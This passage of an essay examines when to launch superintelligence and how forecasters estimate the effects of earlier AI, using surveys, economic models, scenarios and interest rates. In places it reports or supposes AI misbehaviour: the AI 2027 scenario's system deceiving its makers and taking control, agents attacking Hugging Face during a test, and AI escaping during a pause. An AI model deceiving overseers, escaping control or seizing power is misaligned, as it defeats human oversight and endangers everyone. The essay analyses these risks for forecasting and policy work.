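Häggström thinks developers should have the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before they launch superintelligence, and criticises Bostrom for not mentioning consent. Bostrom answered a similar complaint by saying that working out the risks of an operation can help a patient decide without taking the decision away. But a patient usually risks only their own life, while a company that launches superintelligence also decides for everyone who would have refused.

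A third reader compared a 97 per cent chance of human extinction with a plan to kill 97 per cent of people so that the rest could live for 1,400 years. Average life expectancy is the same in both, and the second at least leaves survivors who could have descendants, yet almost everyone would consider it monstrous. Bostrom answered that killing people may be morally different from letting technology continue, and that the second plan also produces very unequal outcomes, but his calculations leave out both considerations.

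Häggström also worries that people will use the paper to justify rushing, while Bostrom can say that he was only exploring one point of view. The paper does say that its analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy, and it acknowledges that nobody has full control over the launch date. *Modifying Jones' AI Dilemma Model*, which adapts Jones's second model, likewise calls its assumption that society can decide about AI collectively "a big if". Rival companies caught in Amodei's prisoner's dilemma might not be able to make a collective decision.

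### If there is no single launch

These models are easiest to apply when superintelligence arrives on a single day and somebody decides whether to release it. Bostrom accepts that deployment may be a gradual series of improvements and releases, but he expects the same trade-offs to apply. Jones's first model is closer to gradual deployment, because people in it use AI for years and can stop at any time.

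Gradual deployment could give people some of AI's benefits before they take the greatest risks, and deploying safer AI early can be a reason to launch more dangerous AI later. Suppose AI that can discover medicines but can't act on its own halves the death rate, so that someone who expected to live 40 more years can now expect 80. If launching superintelligence carries a 50 per cent risk that falls by 10 per cent a year, the longer life expectancy raises the best wait from about nine years to 15 under Bostrom's basic formula.

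In Bostrom's model, keeping superintelligence in a laboratory during a pause before launch adds no risk unless he separately raises the death rate. But a real pause could be dangerous, since OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. If a system had a 10 per cent chance of escaping and causing a catastrophe during a 1.3-year pause, the risk of building superintelligence now and then waiting would be about 33 per cent instead of 26.

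## How forecasters estimate the effect of an earlier date

Any model of when to launch superintelligence needs estimates of how fast AI would make the economy grow and how likely it is to cause a catastrophe. Nobody can observe the effect of the date alone, because if advanced AI arrives in 2030, people will never see what would have happened if it had arrived in 2040. So forecasters question experts, run economic models, write scenarios and study market prices. Each method can produce a number for a world with early AI, but that number may not measure the effect of the early date.

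### Why early AI and its effects are hard to separate

Suppose there is an even chance that the United States and China will get into an arms race over AI. If they do, both spend heavily, so AI arrives early in 60 per cent of cases, and the chance of a military crisis is 50 per cent. If they don't, AI arrives early in 20 per cent of cases, and the chance of a crisis is 10 per cent. In this example, the date of AI's arrival has no effect on the chance of a crisis. The table shows what happens in 100 possible worlds.

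| | AI arrives early | AI arrives late |
|---|---|---|
| Arms race | 30 worlds, 15 with a crisis | 20 worlds, 10 with a crisis |
| No arms race | 10 worlds, 1 with a crisis | 40 worlds, 4 with a crisis |
| Total | 40 worlds, 16 with a crisis (40%) | 60 worlds, 14 with a crisis (23%) |

A forecaster who understands all this will correctly say that the chance of a crisis is 40 per cent if AI arrives early and 23 per cent if it arrives late. But a government that delayed AI without stopping the race would prevent no crises, because the chance would then be 30 per cent at either date.

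The computer scientist Judea Pearl uses different notation for the two quantities. P(crisis | early) is the chance of a crisis in worlds where AI turns out to be early, here 40 per cent. P(crisis | do(early)) is the chance of a crisis if somebody makes AI early and changes nothing else, here 30 per cent. A defence ministry that sees AI arriving early should base its preparations on the first probability, but a legislature deciding whether to delay AI needs the second.

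In this example, comparing early and late AI separately in worlds with and without a race gives the right answer. But if early AI could itself start a race, as ChatGPT's release seems to have done among companies, this comparison would leave out the harm early AI does by starting one. Forecasters therefore have to know what causes what before choosing which worlds to compare.

### Asking experts

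The largest survey of this kind comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, an organisation that studies prediction. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, asked 69 economists, 52 people who work in AI companies or AI policy, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of unusually accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public. They described three levels that AI might reach by 2030:

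- With slow progress, AI can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day.
- With moderate progress, it can do almost all of those that take five days.
- With rapid progress, it outperforms people at most mental and physical tasks, and robots can help in any home or factory.

On average, economists gave these scenarios chances of 39, 47 and 14 per cent, and they forecast the American economy under each. The table gives their median forecasts for 2050. The growth figures for slow and moderate progress come from Morningstar's *AI Isn’t the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect*.

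| American economy in 2050 | Slow progress | Moderate progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth in output | 2.0% | 2.8% | 3.5% |
| Unemployment | 5% | 6% | 6% |
| Workers' share of output | 52% | 50% | 45% |
| Median household income | $91,864 | $95,142 | $100,000 |
| Working hours assisted by generative AI | 25% | 45% | 62% |
| Average life satisfaction, out of 10 | 6.7 | 6.5 | 6.5 |

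Forecast unemployment barely changes with the speed of AI progress because it leaves out people who have stopped looking for work. Economists expected 59.2 per cent of adults to have or be looking for a job in 2050 after slow progress, and 55 per cent after rapid progress. Karger and colleagues put the difference at roughly 10 million jobs, and attribute the loss to AI.

They add in a footnote that worlds with rapid AI progress probably differ from the others in other ways too, so the gap may not be due to AI alone. For example, AI may progress rapidly because the economy is booming and investors have plenty of money. Some of the extra growth would then have happened even with slower AI. If rapid progress instead comes from a military rivalry that disrupts trade, the survey could understate how much AI adds to growth.

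The scenarios don't specify how many years earlier AI arrives. If progress is slow until 2030, AI might reach the rapid scenario's level in 2033 or in 2060, and respondents could imagine either. Economists' forecasts imply that the economy in 2050 would be 25 per cent larger with rapid progress than in their overall forecast. At the overall forecast's growth rate, the economy would reach that size about nine years later. This could mean that rapid progress brings the same economy about nine years sooner, or that the gap between the two economies keeps widening. The forecasts end in 2050, so they can't show whether rapid progress changes the pace or the path.

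The survey came closer to a causal question when it asked about policies. Respondents estimated the effect of each policy by itself, ignoring the political conditions in which a government might adopt it. One policy was a "Manhattan Project for AI", which would spend 0.4 per cent of national output each year on speeding up AI research and infrastructure. Economists' median estimate was that it would add 0.2 or 0.3 percentage points to annual growth in 2030, depending on the scenario. But the survey didn't ask how much sooner the project would make AI arrive, so the estimate can't be converted into an effect per year of earlier arrival.

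The same method can estimate how much a policy would soften the effects of early AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a short summary of the survey, reports that economists expected job retraining to add about 2.76 million people to the workforce if AI progress was rapid.

A better question about the date might be: "Suppose a lucky discovery in 2027 lets a company build this AI three years sooner than it otherwise would, and everything before the discovery is the same. What changes by 2050?" This rules out a boom or an arms race as the reason for the early date. Respondents would still have to imagine the answer, and they may not be good at it. When Karger and colleagues fitted probability distributions to the economists' answers, between 11 and 21 per cent were incoherent, depending on the question. These economists had given the rapid scenario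 too much probability, or too wide a range of results, to fit their own overall forecast.

Karger and colleagues found that most of the variation in economists' long-run forecasts came from different views of what very capable AI would do to the economy, so knowing when AI will arrive wouldn't settle most of the disagreement. The economist Tom Cunningham had argued in 2025 that people disagree about the economic future mainly because they disagree about AI progress. The economists' combined forecasts give about a one-in-seven chance that, with rapid AI progress, fewer than 45 per cent of adults will have or want a job in 2050, which would be far outside American experience.

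The economists who took part were younger, less often cited and more often European than those the researchers invited. Weighting the answers to correct for experience and location made little difference. A more serious limitation is that the survey closed in February 2026, before most of that year's new models came out.

### Changing one number in a model

An economic model avoids the arms-race problem because its user can change one number and keep the rest fixed. Tom Davidson's 2023 takeoff model follows AI from when it can do a small part of people's mental work to when it can do all of it. The user chooses how much computing power each step needs, how fast chips and algorithms improve, and how easily AI can replace human researchers. As AI takes over more research, chips and algorithms improve faster, which brings the next step sooner.

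The model has no setting for AI's arrival date. To make AI arrive earlier, a user has to change another setting, and the result depends on which one. A much simpler version shows why. Suppose the largest AI model today uses 10³⁰ calculations, and that this figure, adjusted for better algorithms, grows tenfold a year. AI can do a fifth of mental work at 10³² and all of it at 10³⁶. Once AI can do a fifth, it speeds up research enough to make the figure grow a hundredfold a year.

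| What changes | AI can do a fifth | AI can do everything | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Year 2 | Year 4 | 2 years |
| Both steps need a tenth of the computing power | Year 1 | Year 3 | 2 years |
| Only the last step gets easier, needing a hundredth | Year 2 | Year 3 | 1 year |

AI that can do everything arrives one year early in both of the last two rows. People first have two years to get used to weaker AI in one row but only one year in the other, so workers and legislators have half as much time to adjust even though the arrival date is the same.

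Sarma and colleagues report that, under a wide range of assumptions, AI in Davidson's model goes from slightly speeding up research to being able to replace researchers in a few years rather than decades. But the result depends mostly on how quickly AI automates research and how much it can ever automate, and neither is well known. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the research feedback loop is still too weak to sustain itself.

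GATE, a model that Ege Erdil and colleagues at the research institute Epoch AI published in 2025, also simulates the whole economy. Investors pay for chips and research, better AI automates more tasks, and the extra output funds more investment. If a user lowers the computing power needed to automate every task, AI arrives sooner because developers have a lower requirement to meet and because investors, expecting returns sooner, spend more from the start.

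This foresight makes GATE a poor guide to AI that arrives sooner than expected. Its simulated investors plan for the early date, whereas real firms and workers may have planned for a later one. GATE also leaves out elections, laws and wars, so it can be used to estimate how earlier automation would affect output, but not whether a different party would be in power at the time.

Experts answering a survey can account for politics, which models mostly leave out, but they may confuse causes with coincidences, whereas a model keeps causes separate. Similar figures from both would be better evidence than either alone, provided the experts hadn't taken theirs from the model. Sarma and colleagues point out that nobody has systematically replicated Davidson's model or tried to find where it fails, and that very few teams build such models. Climate forecasters, by comparison, can check their results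 against those of many competing groups.

### Writing out a scenario

*AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three co-authors published in April 2025, tells the story of a fictional American company called OpenBrain. Its AI learns to do the company's programming and then its research, and by late 2027 progress is extremely fast. The story splits when a leaked memo reveals that the newest system may be deceiving its makers.

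In one ending, the company keeps going because China is close behind. The AI eventually takes control and kills nearly everyone. In the other, the company shuts down the suspect system, brings in outside researchers and builds AI whose reasoning people can read. It still reaches superintelligence in 2028, and the United States makes a deal with China. Most people become rich, but a small committee holds enormous power.

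The two endings share the same history until the decision, so any later difference is supposed to follow from it. This is a causal comparison, which the survey lacks, but it compares two responses to early AI rather than an early date with a late one. In both endings, AI arrives in 2027 and the same people are in charge. Studying the effect of the date would have required a third version in which AI arrives in, say, 2037, after ten more years of elections and safety research.

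A detailed scenario can seem more likely than it is. If it needs ten events to happen, and each has an 80 per cent chance once the earlier ones have happened, the whole scenario has an 11 per cent chance. AI 2027 uses the year its authors thought advanced AI was most likely to arrive, though their median estimates were later. The scenario is more useful for finding decisions that people haven't prepared for, such as who may shut down a suspect system, than for estimating how likely a bad outcome is.

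Precise predictions make a scenario easier to check. When the authors graded their predictions for 2025, they found that progress on what they could measure had been about 65 per cent as fast as in the story. At that speed, events that the story places two years after publication would take about three. This tests their predictions about the pace of AI, but not their predictions about what would follow from the company's decision.

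### What interest rates reveal

People who lend money for 30 years have a reason to think about what the world will be like when they get it back. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish set out the argument in *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*. If people expect to be much richer soon, they have less reason to save, so borrowers have to offer them more. If they expect to be dead, they have less reason to save too. A standard formula for the interest rate after inflation, r, covers both cases:

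r = ρ + δ + γ × g

ρ is how impatient people are, δ is the yearly chance of extinction, g is the growth of consumption, and γ is again how quickly extra consumption loses value. If ρ is 1 per cent, γ is 1.5, growth is 2 per cent and there is no risk of extinction, the interest rate is 4 per cent. If people expect growth of 10 per cent, it rises to 16 per cent. If they instead expect normal growth and a 5 per cent yearly chance of extinction, it is 9 per cent. Even a one-in-five chance of 10 per cent growth raises the rate to a little over 6 per cent.

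Long-term rates were far below such levels in January 2023, when Chow and his co-authors first made the argument. They concluded that investors didn't expect AI to transform the economy or destroy humanity within about 30 years.

One objection is that investors may not have considered that advanced AI could arrive early, and those who have can't easily profit from the others' mistake. Few people can borrow large sums for 30 years at the government's rate, and anyone who bets on extinction can only spend the money before it happens. Workers who fear that AI will take their jobs may also save more, which pushes interest rates down. And if most of the gains go to people who already own shares in AI companies, we can't infer much from average growth about how much everyone else wants to save.

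Rates also move for reasons that have nothing to do with AI. The American government's ten-year borrowing cost after inflation rose from below zero in 2021 to about 2 per cent by the end of 2023, while central banks were fighting inflation. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi tried to separate AI's effect from these other causes by examining rates around major model releases in 2023 and 2024. Long-term rates usually fell and stayed lower for weeks. Such a fall means, according to the formula, that investors had become less confident of rapid growth or less afraid of disaster.

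Interest rates are therefore weak evidence about when investors expect a large change. They are even weaker evidence about whether an early date would do good or harm, since expecting either explosive growth or extinction raises them.

Companies' spending on data centres suggests much shorter timelines. Sarma and colleagues count more than $300 billion a year in spending by Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta, but warn that a company may spend mainly because it fears falling behind, as in an arms race. Heavy spending could be a sign that advanced AI is close, a cause of its early arrival, or both.

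### Earlier than which forecast?

Published forecast dates for AGI and similar milestones span decades. The table shows changes in several of the forecasts that Sarma and colleagues review.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Earlier forecast | Later forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | Machines do every task better than people | 2060, made in 2022 | 2047, made in 2023 |
| Users of the forecasting site Metaculus | AGI, by the site's own test | About 2070, made in 2020 | About 2033, made in early 2026 |
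| Ajeya Cotra's model, based on the brain's computing power | AI that transforms the economy | About 2050, made in 2020 | About 2030, from others' reruns with newer trends |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | AGI | About 2027, made in early 2025 | About 2030, made in late 2025 |

Most of the dates have moved earlier, and Sarma and colleagues regard this as a real signal because the forecasts use different methods. I would give it somewhat less weight than four independent measurements, since the forecasters all saw the same new models come out and many read one another's work.

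The milestones also differ. Metaculus has to use a test that somebody can check, and passing it is easier than doing every task better than people.

### How past forecasts turned out

Nobody can check the accuracy of current AGI forecasts yet, but older predictions are not encouraging. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. Experts' predictions were much like those of non-experts, and much like predictions that had already failed. Forecasters also tended to predict that AI was 15 to 25 years away, regardless of when they made the prediction.

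Forecasters have often underestimated how quickly AI test scores would rise. In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt paid forecasters to predict how well AI would do on a set of competition mathematics problems by June 2022. Their median forecast was about 13 per cent, but the best model scored 50 per cent. Sarma and colleagues report that superforecasters were still underestimating progress a year later, while AI researchers' forecasts had improved.

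Forecasters have more often overestimated than underestimated how quickly AI would change work. The economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon wrote in 1965 that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, another AI pioneer, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would be better at the job within five years, or perhaps ten. American hospitals were still struggling to recruit radiologists in 2025.

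People who use AI can misjudge how much it helps them. In an early 2025 METR experiment, experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer when allowed to use AI tools, but believed the tools had made them 20 per cent faster. The study had only 16 programmers and the tools have since improved, so it is weak evidence of how useful AI is now, but it does give some reason to distrust forecasts that rely on users' own estimates.

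A forecast can also change the date it predicts. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's law, Gordon Moore's observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at regular intervals. Chipmakers began to plan around it because they expected to lose to rivals if they fell behind. A prediction of AGI by 2030 could likewise attract money that brings AGI closer, or alarm governments into slowing it down.

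Sarma and colleagues recommend regular contests on questions that will be answered within six months to two years, to find out whose forecasts to trust. They also want independent teams to rebuild the main models, and economists to help work out how new abilities spread through the economy. These steps would improve forecasts of when AI will arrive and what the world will then look like, but forecasters could do well in every contest without knowing what effects an earlier date would have.

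Forecasters could practise on smaller differences in timing. Google opened its chatbot Bard to users in the United States and Britain in March 2023, but to users in the European Union only in July. Before a staggered release like this, they could predict how much the delay would change programmers' output or students' marks, then compare the countries afterwards. This would test whether they can predict the effect of a release date, although a few months' difference in one product is much smaller than a ten-year difference in advanced AI, and the countries differ in other ways too.
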